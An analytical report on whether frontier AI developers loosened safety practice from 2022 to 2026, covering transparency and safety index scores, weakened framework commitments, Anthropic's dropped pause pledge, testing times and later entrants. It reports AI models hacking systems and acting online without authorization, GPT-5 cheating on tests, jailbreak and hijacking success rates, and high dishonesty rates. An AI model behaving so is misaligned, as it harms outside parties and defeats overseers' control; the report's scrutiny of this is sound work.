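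The questions also changed, and only nine of the 100 indicators in 2025 were identical to those of 2024. Another 55 were new, and the team produced the remaining 36 by altering, splitting or merging old ones. Many became harder to meet. For example, in 2024 a company could earn a point for any clear description of several things its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained for. A few became easier, so that a company that did not know how much energy its training had used could now earn the point by saying so and naming the supplier that did know.

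If harder questions lower every company's score by the same number of points, the whole loss is counted in the within-firm effect. The entry effect does not change, because newcomers and continuing companies faced the same questions in 2025. For example, if the new questionnaire lowered the scores of the four large developers and the newcomers by five points each, the true within-firm effect would be −8.5 instead of −13.5, and its share of the decline would drop from 69% to 58%. Nobody has rescored the 2024 reports on the 2025 questions, so the questionnaire's actual effect on scores is unknown.

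Some of the retreat is real. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power in 2024 but named no supplier in 2025. Meta listed the categories of risk it had considered for Llama 2 but not for Llama 4, and it published no technical report on Llama 4. These examples show companies disclosing less, but a company that stops describing a precaution may still be taking it.

### Transparency and safety

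Much of the index has no close connection with safety. A third of the questions concern the resources used to build the model, including the water used in training and the pay of data labellers. A company also earns a point for publishing its model's weights, even though it can't withdraw the model afterwards. On the questions about how companies built their models, DeepSeek earned three-quarters of the points and OpenAI earned none, but few people would conclude from this that DeepSeek was the more careful developer.

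Seventeen of the 2025 indicators come nearer to safety practice. They cover the evaluation of risks, the safeguards trained into the model and the monitoring of problems after release. The results that Wan and colleagues published for these three groups of questions give the following scores:

| Company | Risks (of 5) | Model safeguards (of 5) | Monitoring after release (of 7) | Total (of 17) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
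| OpenAI | 3 | 4 | 5 | 12 |
| Anthropic | 3 | 4 | 4 | 11 |
| Google | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Meta | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Alibaba | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta satisfied 47% of these on average, and the three newcomers satisfied 4%. The entry effect for this part of the index is about −18 on a 100-point scale, three times the figure for the full index. The full index therefore understates how far the newcomers lag in what they disclose about safety. The caution about reports written by outsiders also applies here. The research team acknowledged that English-language searches may have missed some of what Chinese companies publish, although a Chinese speaker did an extra search.

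There is no matching within-firm figure because the questions about monitoring were new in 2025 and those about risks and safeguards had changed too much to compare.

### Safety grades, 2025 to 2026

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is closer to the subject. It began in 2024, and the fourth edition, published in July 2026, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, plans for controlling AI that could threaten humanity, governance, and information sharing. The institute gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded each company in each area, and each expert chose how to weight the indicators. The institute averages their grades on a scale where an A is 4.0, a C is 2.0 and an F is 0.

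| Company | Winter 2025 grade | Summer 2026 grade | Summer 2026 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | not graded | F | 0.33 |

Between the Winter 2025 and Summer 2026 editions, the average score of the eight companies graded in both fell from 1.56 to 1.39, a within-firm effect of −0.16. Mistral joined with a score more than a point below their average, which lowered the overall average by another 0.12. On a quick reading, within-firm drift caused nearly three-fifths of the decline.

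Hardly any of that drift came from the established developers. The eight lost a net 1.31 points, of which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind account for 0.11. Most of the rest came from xAI and DeepSeek, which both fell from a D to an F, while Meta improved. The average for the whole group fell by 0.28, and the three leaders contributed between 0.01 and 0.02 of that. The formula counts any firm present at both dates as continuing, and by the end of 2025 that included several later entrants.

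The leaders' grades moved surprisingly little, given that the Future of Life Institute criticised all three for retreating from pledges to pause. This may be because safety frameworks are only one of six areas, and the reviewers saw improvements in others, such as OpenAI's wider use of outside testers. A reader who cares mainly about the pledges to pause would want to give them more weight than the overall grade does.

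Starting the comparison half a year earlier reverses the direction of the within-firm effect. From the Summer 2025 edition to Summer 2026, the average score of the seven companies graded both times rose by 0.07. Adding Alibaba and Mistral lowered the overall average by 0.19, so it fell by 0.12. Percentages aren't useful here, because entry would account for about 160% of the decline.

All these movements are small compared with possible shifts in grading. The gap between neighbouring grades, such as C and C+, is about 0.3. If one of the seven reviewers were replaced by someone who marked every company a full letter lower, the average would fall by 0.14, almost as much as the entire within-firm effect since winter. The panel did change between editions, and because the institute keeps individual grades confidential, outsiders cannot compare only the reviewers who served both times.

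The questions changed less than in the transparency index, with 35 of the 37 indicators kept from the previous edition. The two new indicators, on serious incidents and military use, both count towards the grade for current harms, so they could have lowered a company's grade for something it was already doing in 2025.

Mistral had reached the frontier by July 2024, two years before it received its first grade. The −0.12 that the formula assigns to Mistral's entry therefore belongs to an earlier period.

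### The entry effect since 2022

Neither index goes back to 2022, when the period begins. A single recent edition is still enough to estimate the entry effect, sE × (E2 − C2), because the formula uses only scores from the later date, provided other evidence shows which companies entered after 2022.

In the Summer 2026 grades, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind average 2.32. If the other six all count as later entrants, they average 0.75 and make up two-thirds of the group, which gives an entry effect of −1.04, a full letter grade. If Meta counts as established, the effect is −0.79. Both estimates are several times larger than the −0.12 or −0.19 found by tracking which companies joined the index. These larger estimates depend on which companies the institute chose to grade, and adding another weak newcomer would make the effect look larger.

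The within-firm effect cannot be calculated this way because nobody scored the same companies in 2022. For drift among the three leaders to match an entry effect of −1.04, they would have had to average about 3.36 that year, a B+. None of them had a published safety framework at the time, so they would presumably have failed that area. If the six areas counted equally, they would have needed straight As in the other five to reach that average.

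That is hard to believe of companies that had barely begun to report on dangerous capabilities. By this index's criteria, the arrival of new developers has probably lowered the average since 2022 by more than any drift among the three leaders, who may score higher now than they would have then. Companies earn points for having a framework, a testing programme and a whistleblowing policy, and they built most of these during the period. The criteria are a weaker measure of whether precautions kept pace with the models, which were far more dangerous in 2026 than in 2022. A developer could therefore have risen from a D to a C while its precautions fell further behind the risks it was creating.

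## Checking whether established developers loosened their practice

In their safety frameworks, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have retreated from promises they first made in 2023 and 2024. The evidence about their conduct is more mixed, and comes from press reports, the companies' own admissions and, more recently, a few outside reviews.

### Weakened, strengthened and added commitments

*Silent Revision* is the largest comparison of successive frameworks. It covers every public version from twelve developers, seven of which have issued more than one. It splits each document into commitments, meaning statements that the company will do something, may do it or does it as standing practice, and looks for each commitment's counterpart in the next version. A change counts as material if it alters what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how strongly it binds, what the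 company will disclose or what follows from a test result. Replacing "will" with "may" is therefore material, while rewording at the same strength is not. The study traced 710 commitments over twelve pairs of consecutive versions.

Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it out of the framework's binding text. That is 75%. The developers also added 173 commitments that had no earlier counterpart. Regrouped by developer, the study's counts look like this:

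| Developer | Revisions traced | Existing commitments | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2 | 142 | 103 | 14 | 48 |
| OpenAI | 1 | 41 | 30 | 2 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | 72 | 23 | 17 | 19 |
| Meta | 1 | 49 | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| xAI | 4 | 175 | 43 | 23 | 22 |
| Microsoft | 1 | 40 | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| Naver | 1 | 17 | 11 | 4 | 9 |

(A commitment that lasts through several revisions counts once in each. The rows add up to 307 changes to existing commitments, one more than the study's text gives.)

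The three established developers weakened 156 commitments and strengthened 33. xAI weakened 43 and strengthened 23, while Meta weakened 11 and strengthened 13. The weakening was uneven among the established developers. Anthropic accounts for two-thirds of the 156 weakened commitments, and Google DeepMind's most recent revision strengthened ten commitments and weakened six.

A company with more commitments has more to weaken, so it helps to compare shares instead of totals. Over the revisions in the table, the established developers weakened 61% of their existing commitments, xAI 25% and Meta 22%. The xAI figure is low partly because two of its four revisions changed very little; in the other two it weakened 46%. So the established developers retreated further even in proportion to what they had promised. But these shares don't account for how firm each commitment was to begin with. A company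 can weaken a promise to stop training in many ways, but it can hardly weaken a statement that it may consider outside advice.

Including the additions changes the result more. If each one counts as a strengthening, the whole group made 250 changes for the better and 230 for the worse. Meta made 70 for the better and 11 for the worse, and xAI made about as many of each. The established developers still made more changes for the worse (156) than for the better (110).

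Such sums give every commitment equal weight, though some clearly matter more than others. Microsoft used to discuss every six months how its framework might need to improve and now does so at least every twelve, which counts as one weakening. OpenAI's decision to make outside evaluation discretionary also counts as one, though the company had earlier promised to "continue to enable external research and government access". Google DeepMind has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Its earlier text gave a doubling of the rate of progress as an example of a dangerous speed-up. The newer text gives no number, which leaves the company more room to decide whether a model has reached the threshold.

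The coding has weaknesses too. A Claude model, made by Anthropic, did the first pass. The author then judged 244 of the 710 rows one by one and accepted the rest after a spot-check of 45 led to one change. The author later reviewed 249 rows that were disputed in further checks, but the other coders in those checks were also language models, and no second person coded anything independently. In a sample of 50, two other Claude models put the share of weakenings at 77% and 78%, compared with 85% in the final codes. A different coder would probably shrink the result a little without reversing it. Of the 230 weakenings, 54 were mixed, with one part of a commitment loosened and another tightened. Excluding those lowers the overall share to 70%.

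The sample also leans towards large rewrites. The twelve pairs leave out seven others, including Google DeepMind's first revision and six of Anthropic's eight. The author traced one of those six separately, from version 3.0 to 3.1, and found that Anthropic had kept 56 of 61 commitments unchanged, weakened four and added one. The companies' published accounts did not identify 64% of the changes clearly enough for a reader to tell what had changed and in which direction.

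### The pause commitment in Anthropic's version 3.0

Anthropic's February 2026 revision, from version 2.2 to 3.0, weakened, removed or moved 56 of 69 commitments, more than any other revision in the study. Of these, the promise to pause drew the most attention.

Anthropic's original policy, from September 2023, committed it to stop scaling its models or delay releasing them whenever it could not keep up with the safety procedures they required. That commitment had softened well before 2026. *Silent Revision* compares passages showing that under version 2.0, from October 2024, a model whose safeguards weren't ready no longer triggered an automatic pause. Anthropic would instead "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", and two of its executives could approve quicker or simpler measures that gave the same assurance. Version 2.2 still strictly required a pause in one situation.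 If a model in training became as capable as one that needed the company's stronger level of security against theft, Anthropic would stop training until it had that security in place.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's RSP keeps a duty to delay only when Anthropic is ahead. If the company has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it will hold back development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI analysis, that Anthropic used to commit to security strong enough to stop thieves working for a state, but now recommends it for the whole industry instead. Anthropic has also dropped its promise to make a written case that it had reduced the risks of any model able to do an entry-level researcher's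 job.

How much this took away depends on how firm the old promise was. Williams and Freund point out that it had always included an escape clause about competitors, in a footnote. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, wrote in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy, though he granted that it was easy to get the impression that the company had given up that freedom. Many outsiders had that impression. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some had stopped believing any laboratory's promises. Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting people who thought the pause was binding.

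Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons in its announcement. One was that its thresholds had turned out to be blurry. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high either. It had supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results remained ambiguous. Another reason was that governments had moved away from safety rules and towards competitiveness and growth. The company also thought it might be unable to meet the higher requirements alone, and cited a RAND report which judged that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible".

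The underlying argument in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) is that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges in the same passage that "this situation has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise in anticipation of the problem.

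The reasons are not equally good. Blurry thresholds make a pause rule hard to apply, but they are at least as much a reason for caution, and Anthropic says it did put the stronger safeguards in place when it couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. If the required security is impossible, that is also an argument for keeping the pledge, because a company that promises not to go on without a protection nobody can build has promised to stop, which is what the people who valued the pledge wanted. Williams and Freund add a better argument for the change. If crossing a threshold would mean huge costs or a halt, a company has an incentive to decide that its model hasn't crossed it. They preferred an honest retreat to a promise the company would not keep, but they thought dropping the pledge made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks.

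Version 3.0 also added 26 commitments, by the count in *Silent Revision*. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months explaining what its models can do, how they might cause a catastrophe and why the company decided to proceed. The reports also cover models it uses only internally if they could pose significant extra risks. Anthropic must maintain a public roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and grade its own progress. If a competitor has more effective protections at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match them. An outside reviewer must examine a Risk Report only when a model could automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams and Anthropic has heavily redacted the report.

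The revision left existing precautions in place. Anthropic had switched on its stronger safeguards in May 2025, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and version 3.0 commits it to keeping them at least as strong. The revision did change the promise about more dangerous future models, but Williams and Freund had always doubted that Anthropic would really pause. If they were right, the February 2026 revision lowered the written standard much more than it lowered the standard Anthropic was likely to follow.

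### Shorter tests and late reports

The time OpenAI spent testing its models is more direct evidence of its conduct, although most of the information comes from unnamed insiders. The company said it spent six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it in March 2023. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed the safety tests of a later model, GPT-4o, into one week. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing people familiar with the process, reported that testers had six months with GPT-4, while some had less than a week with the reasoning model o3.

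OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, which could explain some of the difference. Testers also had less idea what to expect from GPT-4 than from o3. But one person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into the work. A one-week test would have missed them unless testers had become much faster at finding such capabilities.

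An outside tester who has a few weeks and can read a model's private reasoning may learn more than one who has six months but sees only its final answers. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) calls METR's pre-release evaluation of GPT-5 "a big step forward". METR used AI to read GPT-5's written reasoning for signs that the model was deliberately doing badly on tests, and concluded that this was unlikely. In the same readings, METR found many cases of the model cheating. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions meant to show whether the test results could be misleading.

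Google fell short on disclosure. It had published detailed technical reports with Gemini 1.0 in December 2023 and Gemini 1.5 in February 2024. But when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025, it did so without a model card, its equivalent of a system card, and published one three weeks later. Google said the first release was experimental, but the public could already use the model, and Google had promised public reports in the White House commitments. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking the commitments it had made in Seoul. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without ever publishing a system card, saying that the model wasn't a frontier model.

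Google may have finished its tests in March and been slow to write them up, so the late report doesn't show that the tests were late. But for three weeks, nobody outside the company could tell whether it had tested the model properly.

### Lapses and slowdowns in 2026

By 2026 the models had become dangerous enough for lapses in testing to affect people outside the laboratory. In July an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reported that on 18 August OpenAI said it would slow development of new models while it overhauled its research and training systems. The newsletter also reported that OpenAI had delayed a release that week, citing a safety review.

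Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. The company had turned off the models' safeguards against hacking to measure how well they could hack, and a contractor's misconfigured test environment let them reach the internet. In a separate test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions online after the testers deliberately gave it internet access. Anthropic attributed the incidents to "a failure of operational security" and to the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It had earlier told Congress in a letter that misconfiguration was the better explanation, but it later walked the letter back.

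The incidents show that precautions had not kept up with the models' capabilities. This does not prove that either company had become more careless, since the models were also far more capable than those of 2023.

Anthropic disclosed a longer-running lapse in its 186-page Risk Report of August 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on that document for security specialists, highlights a gap in the company's classifiers, the filters for dangerous content. The gap went unnoticed for eleven months, and finding it led the company to revise its estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. This is closer to the drift that Rasmussen described than anything in version 3.0. Nobody decided to weaken the filters, and no visible accident drew attention to the fault. The written commitment also stayed the same, so a comparison of frameworks would not reveal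 the gap. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz discusses other admissions in the same document, including a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources.

The public knows about these faults largely because Anthropic published them. A developer that issues no risk report can have a filter fail for eleven months without outsiders hearing of it, so counting admitted lapses would make the companies that admit them look worse.

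Both companies also took steps in 2026 that slowed them down. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had each reported slowing their reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success, to improve safety. In October Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to a critic who had listed version 3.0 among the company's failings. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that Amodei defended the change as needed flexibility and listed steps from the same year that had disadvantaged Anthropic, such as delaying the Mythos model and filtering heavily for biological weapons. Mowshowitz accepted that the disadvantage was considerable, but thought that in several cases other considerations had left Anthropic little choice.

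OpenAI slowed down only after an agent had broken into another company's systems, so it is hard to say how much credit the slowdown deserves. This fits Rasmussen's account of people finding the boundary by crossing it. The slowdown is still an improvement in conduct, and a study that stopped in 2025 would have missed it.

### What developers did in 2022

The retreats described so far are all measured from a high point, while the baseline for the case that practice has improved is 2022, before the first safety framework. That year, no developer regularly reported on catastrophic risk or routinely gave outsiders its models to test. OpenAI asked outside experts to probe its image generator DALL-E 2 that spring and published a summary of the risks, but it released ChatGPT in November without a similar report.

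In 2022 the companies had almost none of the safety measures that critics now accuse them of weakening. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly similar to its own within months, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have followed its example. By 2026 laboratories had thresholds for dangerous capabilities, filters for biological weapons, staff who enforce the policy and outsiders who read internal documents. On this view, the revisions counted in *Silent Revision* are corrections to rules that companies wrote before they knew what they could do.

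The growth of outside scrutiny is the best evidence that established developers did not loosen their practice. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) assessed the risk that the company's deployed models might act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, and found it very low but not negligible. Anthropic released the report with an independent review by METR. *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk* called it the first time a developer had made "something like a safety case" for a model, meaning a structured argument that the model is safe enough to use. A few months later Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot study behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which looked at the risk of AI agents going rogue inside the companies that build them and had no equivalent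 in 2022.

These reviews have been critical. Anthropic argued in February 2026 that there was very little risk of its models setting off a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support that claim. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August report's section on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* gave METR's best guess that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July. They thought so mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and to a lesser degree because of safeguards or training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment",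 and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This bears on the argument from 2022. If the risk is low chiefly because of what the models can't do, then the public's safety does not yet depend on the frameworks, filters and reports of the past four years. Those measures would have to keep the public safe as the models improve, and METR's reviewers were not convinced that they could. In August 2026, Anthropic also raised its own estimate of the risk from misalignment from very low to low.

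The reviewers also worked on Anthropic's terms. Jurkovic and colleagues had only the company's internal version of the report to work from and describe their review as fairly lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but it made no cuts, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. METR had much wider access for its next study, of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR could disclose this because its terms allowed it to reveal when a company had used its right to redact. The companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but found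 it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### A fall from which year

The choice of starting year affects the comparison differently for each kind of practice. Written promises have grown since 2022 but weakened since their peak. Anthropic's promise to pause was strongest in September 2023, and most of the weakening since then came in two revisions, in October 2024 and February 2026. Google published its model reports most promptly in the winter of 2023 to 2024 and became less prompt in the spring of 2025. Outside review has been most active in 2026, so there is no earlier peak from which to measure a decline.

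OpenAI's testing time is evidence that not every safety practice has improved since 2022. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August of that year, and outside experts, including the team that later became METR, were examining it months before its release. The six months of testing that testers remember therefore began before any company had a safety framework. By the spring of 2025, OpenAI had a framework, a dedicated preparedness team and published thresholds, but some of the people testing its newest model had less than a week.

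## Checking what safety processes the later entrants had

A later entrant's thin safety process counts towards the entry effect only if it was already thin when the company's models came near the frontier. If the company started out careful and loosened its process later, the decline counts as drift. The records of xAI, Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Mistral contain examples of both, along with a few clear improvements.

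### xAI and the 50% limit

xAI came near the frontier with Grok 3 in February 2025 and published a draft safety framework the same month. The draft did not cover Grok 3, because xAI (2025) expected it to apply only to "future models not currently in development". Its limits were placeholders. For a test of practical virology the entry read "X%", with 15% as an example, against a score of 22.1% for the average expert. The draft also proposed a limit for MASK, a test of honesty that compares what a model says when asked neutrally with what it says under pressure to lie. The example there was lying less than 50% of the time. xAI promised an updated version within three months, but it missed the deadline of 10 May, as Dataconomy's *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline* (2025) reported.

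xAI published the full framework on 20 August, together with its first model card, which covered Grok 4. The model had been on sale for about six weeks. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that earlier versions of Grok were willing to help with serious crimes. After xAI gave the model standing instructions to refuse, Grok 4 answered almost none of the thousands of criminal requests in the company's tests. These results describe the version available in August. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post from the monitoring site AI Lab Watch, says that xAI apparently added the instructions against misuse late that month, so people who used Grok 4 in July probably had a less guarded model.

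With its safeguards switched off, Grok 4 scored between 60% and 71% on the virology test, roughly three times the expert average. xAI put filters for biological and chemical weapons on all its products in response.

The August framework was stronger than the draft in some ways and weaker in others. It covered xAI's current models and listed steps in making a biological or chemical weapon that the filters would block, which xAI had worked out with outside specialists. But the draft had said that in an emergency xAI "would immediately notify" the police and would shut down a system that made a catastrophe more likely, while the version that xAI (2025) adopted in August said it "may" do either.

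The August framework also set two numerical limits. A model could be released only if it lied on fewer than half of the MASK questions, the figure the draft had given as an example, and answered fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, a limit the draft had not included. Grok 4 met the MASK limit, lying on 43% of the questions.

Six days later xAI published the *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), which reports a dishonesty rate of 71.9% for a coding model. xAI argued that the model was meant for programming and that few people would use it as a general assistant, so the result did not "currently pose serious concerns". But the card also says that xAI ran most of its usual tests on the model because it can serve as a general-purpose chatbot. The framework had made no exception for coding models. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own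 safety commitments*, adds that the danger of losing control is arguably greater with a model that carries out tasks by itself. Grok Code Fast 1 was also easier to hijack than Grok 4, with attackers succeeding in diverting it from its task 26.9% of the time, compared with 2%.

The breach is good evidence about xAI's process. The company chose the test and set a lenient limit itself, and the limit still didn't stop the first model that exceeded it. According to Gallagher, a later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with the kind of misalignment that could cause a catastrophe. On that view, the breach may not have endangered anyone, and passing the test would also have meant little.

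Both limits were still there in December 2025, when xAI (2025) rewrote the framework to comply with a new Californian law. In the revision that took effect on 30 June 2026, the section on deciding whether a risk is acceptable contains no numbers. xAI (2026) promises to go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable after considering "all the available evidence". Other parts of the revision are stronger. It treats hacking as a core danger, whereas earlier versions relied on the model's ordinary refusals because Grok was worse at hacking than a human professional. It also plans for state-backed thieves and requires evaluation before public release. But outsiders can't check xAI's overall judgement the way several of them checked a model card against the 50% limit.

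The paperwork also gives little indication of how quickly xAI deals with a known problem. Dataconomy mentioned in May 2025 that Grok would undress women in photographs if asked. xAI restricted Grok's image editing in January 2026, after users produced large numbers of sexualised pictures of real people and regulators in several countries opened investigations. The Future of Life Institute reviewed xAI that summer and found no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

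### Meta's open models and its closed one

Meta had no safety framework when it released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, but it had done some relevant testing. Its technical paper on the Llama 3 models describes trials in which volunteers attempted hacking tasks or planned chemical and biological attacks, some with the model's help and some without. Meta concluded that the model gave them no significant advantage. It also published a filter for the model, though anyone running Llama on their own machine could leave it out.

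The framework followed in February 2025. Meta promised to stop developing a model that would uniquely enable a catastrophic attack, if it could not reduce the risk. "Uniquely" sets a high threshold, because a model that made such an attack much easier, but did not make it possible, would fall into a lower tier. Meta would keep that model in-house until it had reduced the risk.

Llama 4 came out two months later. Its model card named the critical risks Meta had looked at, including chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, child safety and cyberattacks, but Meta published no technical report with detailed results. Meta had therefore told the public more about its testing in 2024, when it had no framework, than in 2025, when it had one. Someone who only counted frameworks would record this decline in disclosure as an improvement.

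Meta's 2026 revision added many more commitments than it weakened. The Future of Life Institute credits the company with giving more detail on how it identifies risks and models threats, adding provisions on loss of control, and rewarding outsiders who report flaws that could lead to a catastrophe. The institute also lists Meta among the four companies that weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. It says Meta undermines a reasonable whistleblowing policy by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

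The larger change may be in how Meta releases its models. Meta kept the weights of Muse Spark private, perhaps for commercial reasons. This gave it a degree of control over its best model that it never had over Llama, whose weights are still in circulation.

### DeepSeek and China's binding rules

DeepSeek published the weights of R1 in January 2025 without a safety framework. Six months later, the Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) listed "None" for R1 under biological and chemical tests, compared with more than ten for Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus. DeepSeek may have run tests that it kept private. In September 2025 it published a safety assessment in a *Nature* paper on R1. DeepSeek rated the model's own safety as moderate, about level with a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and as better when combined with the risk-control system around DeepSeek's service. People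 who download the weights don't get that system. As of June 2026 the company still had not published a framework.

CAISI, the US government's testing centre, examined several DeepSeek models that same September. When it used a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get past a model's refusals, an updated version of R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Agents built on R1 were also 12 times as likely as those models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them. CAISI belongs to a government that is competing with China over AI, so other evidence is worth checking. Ubicloud, a cloud-computing company, later compared DeepSeek V4 Pro and two other open-weight models with Claude Opus 4.8, and all three did worse. The gap was widest against automated attackers that adapt as they go. In some cases the open models refused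 in the visible answer but spelled out the forbidden content in their written reasoning, which a test that grades only the answer would miss.

DeepSeek's defenders can argue that Western scorecards measure the wrong things. The scorecards reward companies for writing and publishing their own rules, whereas Chinese developers have had to follow the state's rules since August 2023. A company that offers generative AI to the Chinese public must pass a security assessment and register its model with the authorities. Under a February 2024 technical standard for this assessment, the developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and the model must decline at least 95% of the questions it is supposed to refuse. When R1 was released, no American developer had to pass a comparable test before launching a model.

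This fairly corrects the idea that a company without a framework has no safety process, but it does much less to answer worries about catastrophe. Most of the 31 risks in the Chinese standard concern political content, discrimination, commercial misconduct and personal rights, and the standard sets no pass mark for help with biological weapons or for loss of control. The rules govern services offered to the public in China, so someone who downloads R1 in another country gets whatever refusals DeepSeek trained into the model but none of the monitoring the rules require.

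The Future of Life Institute says the ratings of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai "largely" reflect the Chinese regulatory environment, so without it the three would presumably have scored even lower. Its reviewers described leaving the most extreme risks to the government as "complete passivity". The three companies' models behave quite differently from one another under the same rules, which suggests that much still depends on each company's choices.

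### Alibaba, Moonshot and Mistral

Alibaba had no published safety framework when its Qwen models drew close to the leaders in July 2025, and it still had none a year later. It does divide safety work between a team that makes the Qwen models safer and a company-wide security team. The Future of Life Institute found that Qwen did better than expected on safety tests and that Alibaba disclosed more than its Chinese peers about its models' tendency to misbehave.

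Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, Moonshot took the unusual precaution of removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. According to The Next Web, this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. For an open-weight model, this is a better safeguard than refusals, because users can strip out refusals but would need to train the model further on the right material to restore the missing knowledge. But the previous Kimi model had scored only 33% on the same test, so K3.1 Pro was still far better at hacking than its predecessor when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November.

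Test results for a Kimi model depend on who is running it. Agarwal (2026) audited an earlier model, Kimi K3, both on Moonshot's own service, with its filter on and the model reasoning before it answered, and on a third party's copy of the weights, without the filter or the reasoning. The results differed enough that Agarwal thought no single score was stable enough to base policy on. The same problem affects any comparison between an open model and a closed one, since outsiders can only test the closed model with its owner's protections in place.

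Mistral signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, two months before its models came close to the frontier, promising a safety framework by early 2025. It still had not published one by the summer of 2026. DeepSeek and Alibaba made no such promise. Mistral has also signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires signatories to give regulators a framework, so a private document may exist. The Future of Life Institute reported that Mistral's models had weak results on safety tests and that its leaders consistently played down the most serious risks.

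### What the published frameworks contain

A company can publish a safety framework without committing itself to much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks that companies had published after the Seoul summit. It used 65 criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which cover how a company identifies, analyses and responds to risks, and who is in charge. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere, a Canadian developer, lowest with 8%. The median was 18%.

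Almost all the companies shared the worst gaps. None reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so some of the shortfall comes from companies not doing what a rival already does. Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments had weakened between versions without clear justification. The change from "would" to "may" in xAI's emergency procedures fits that description.

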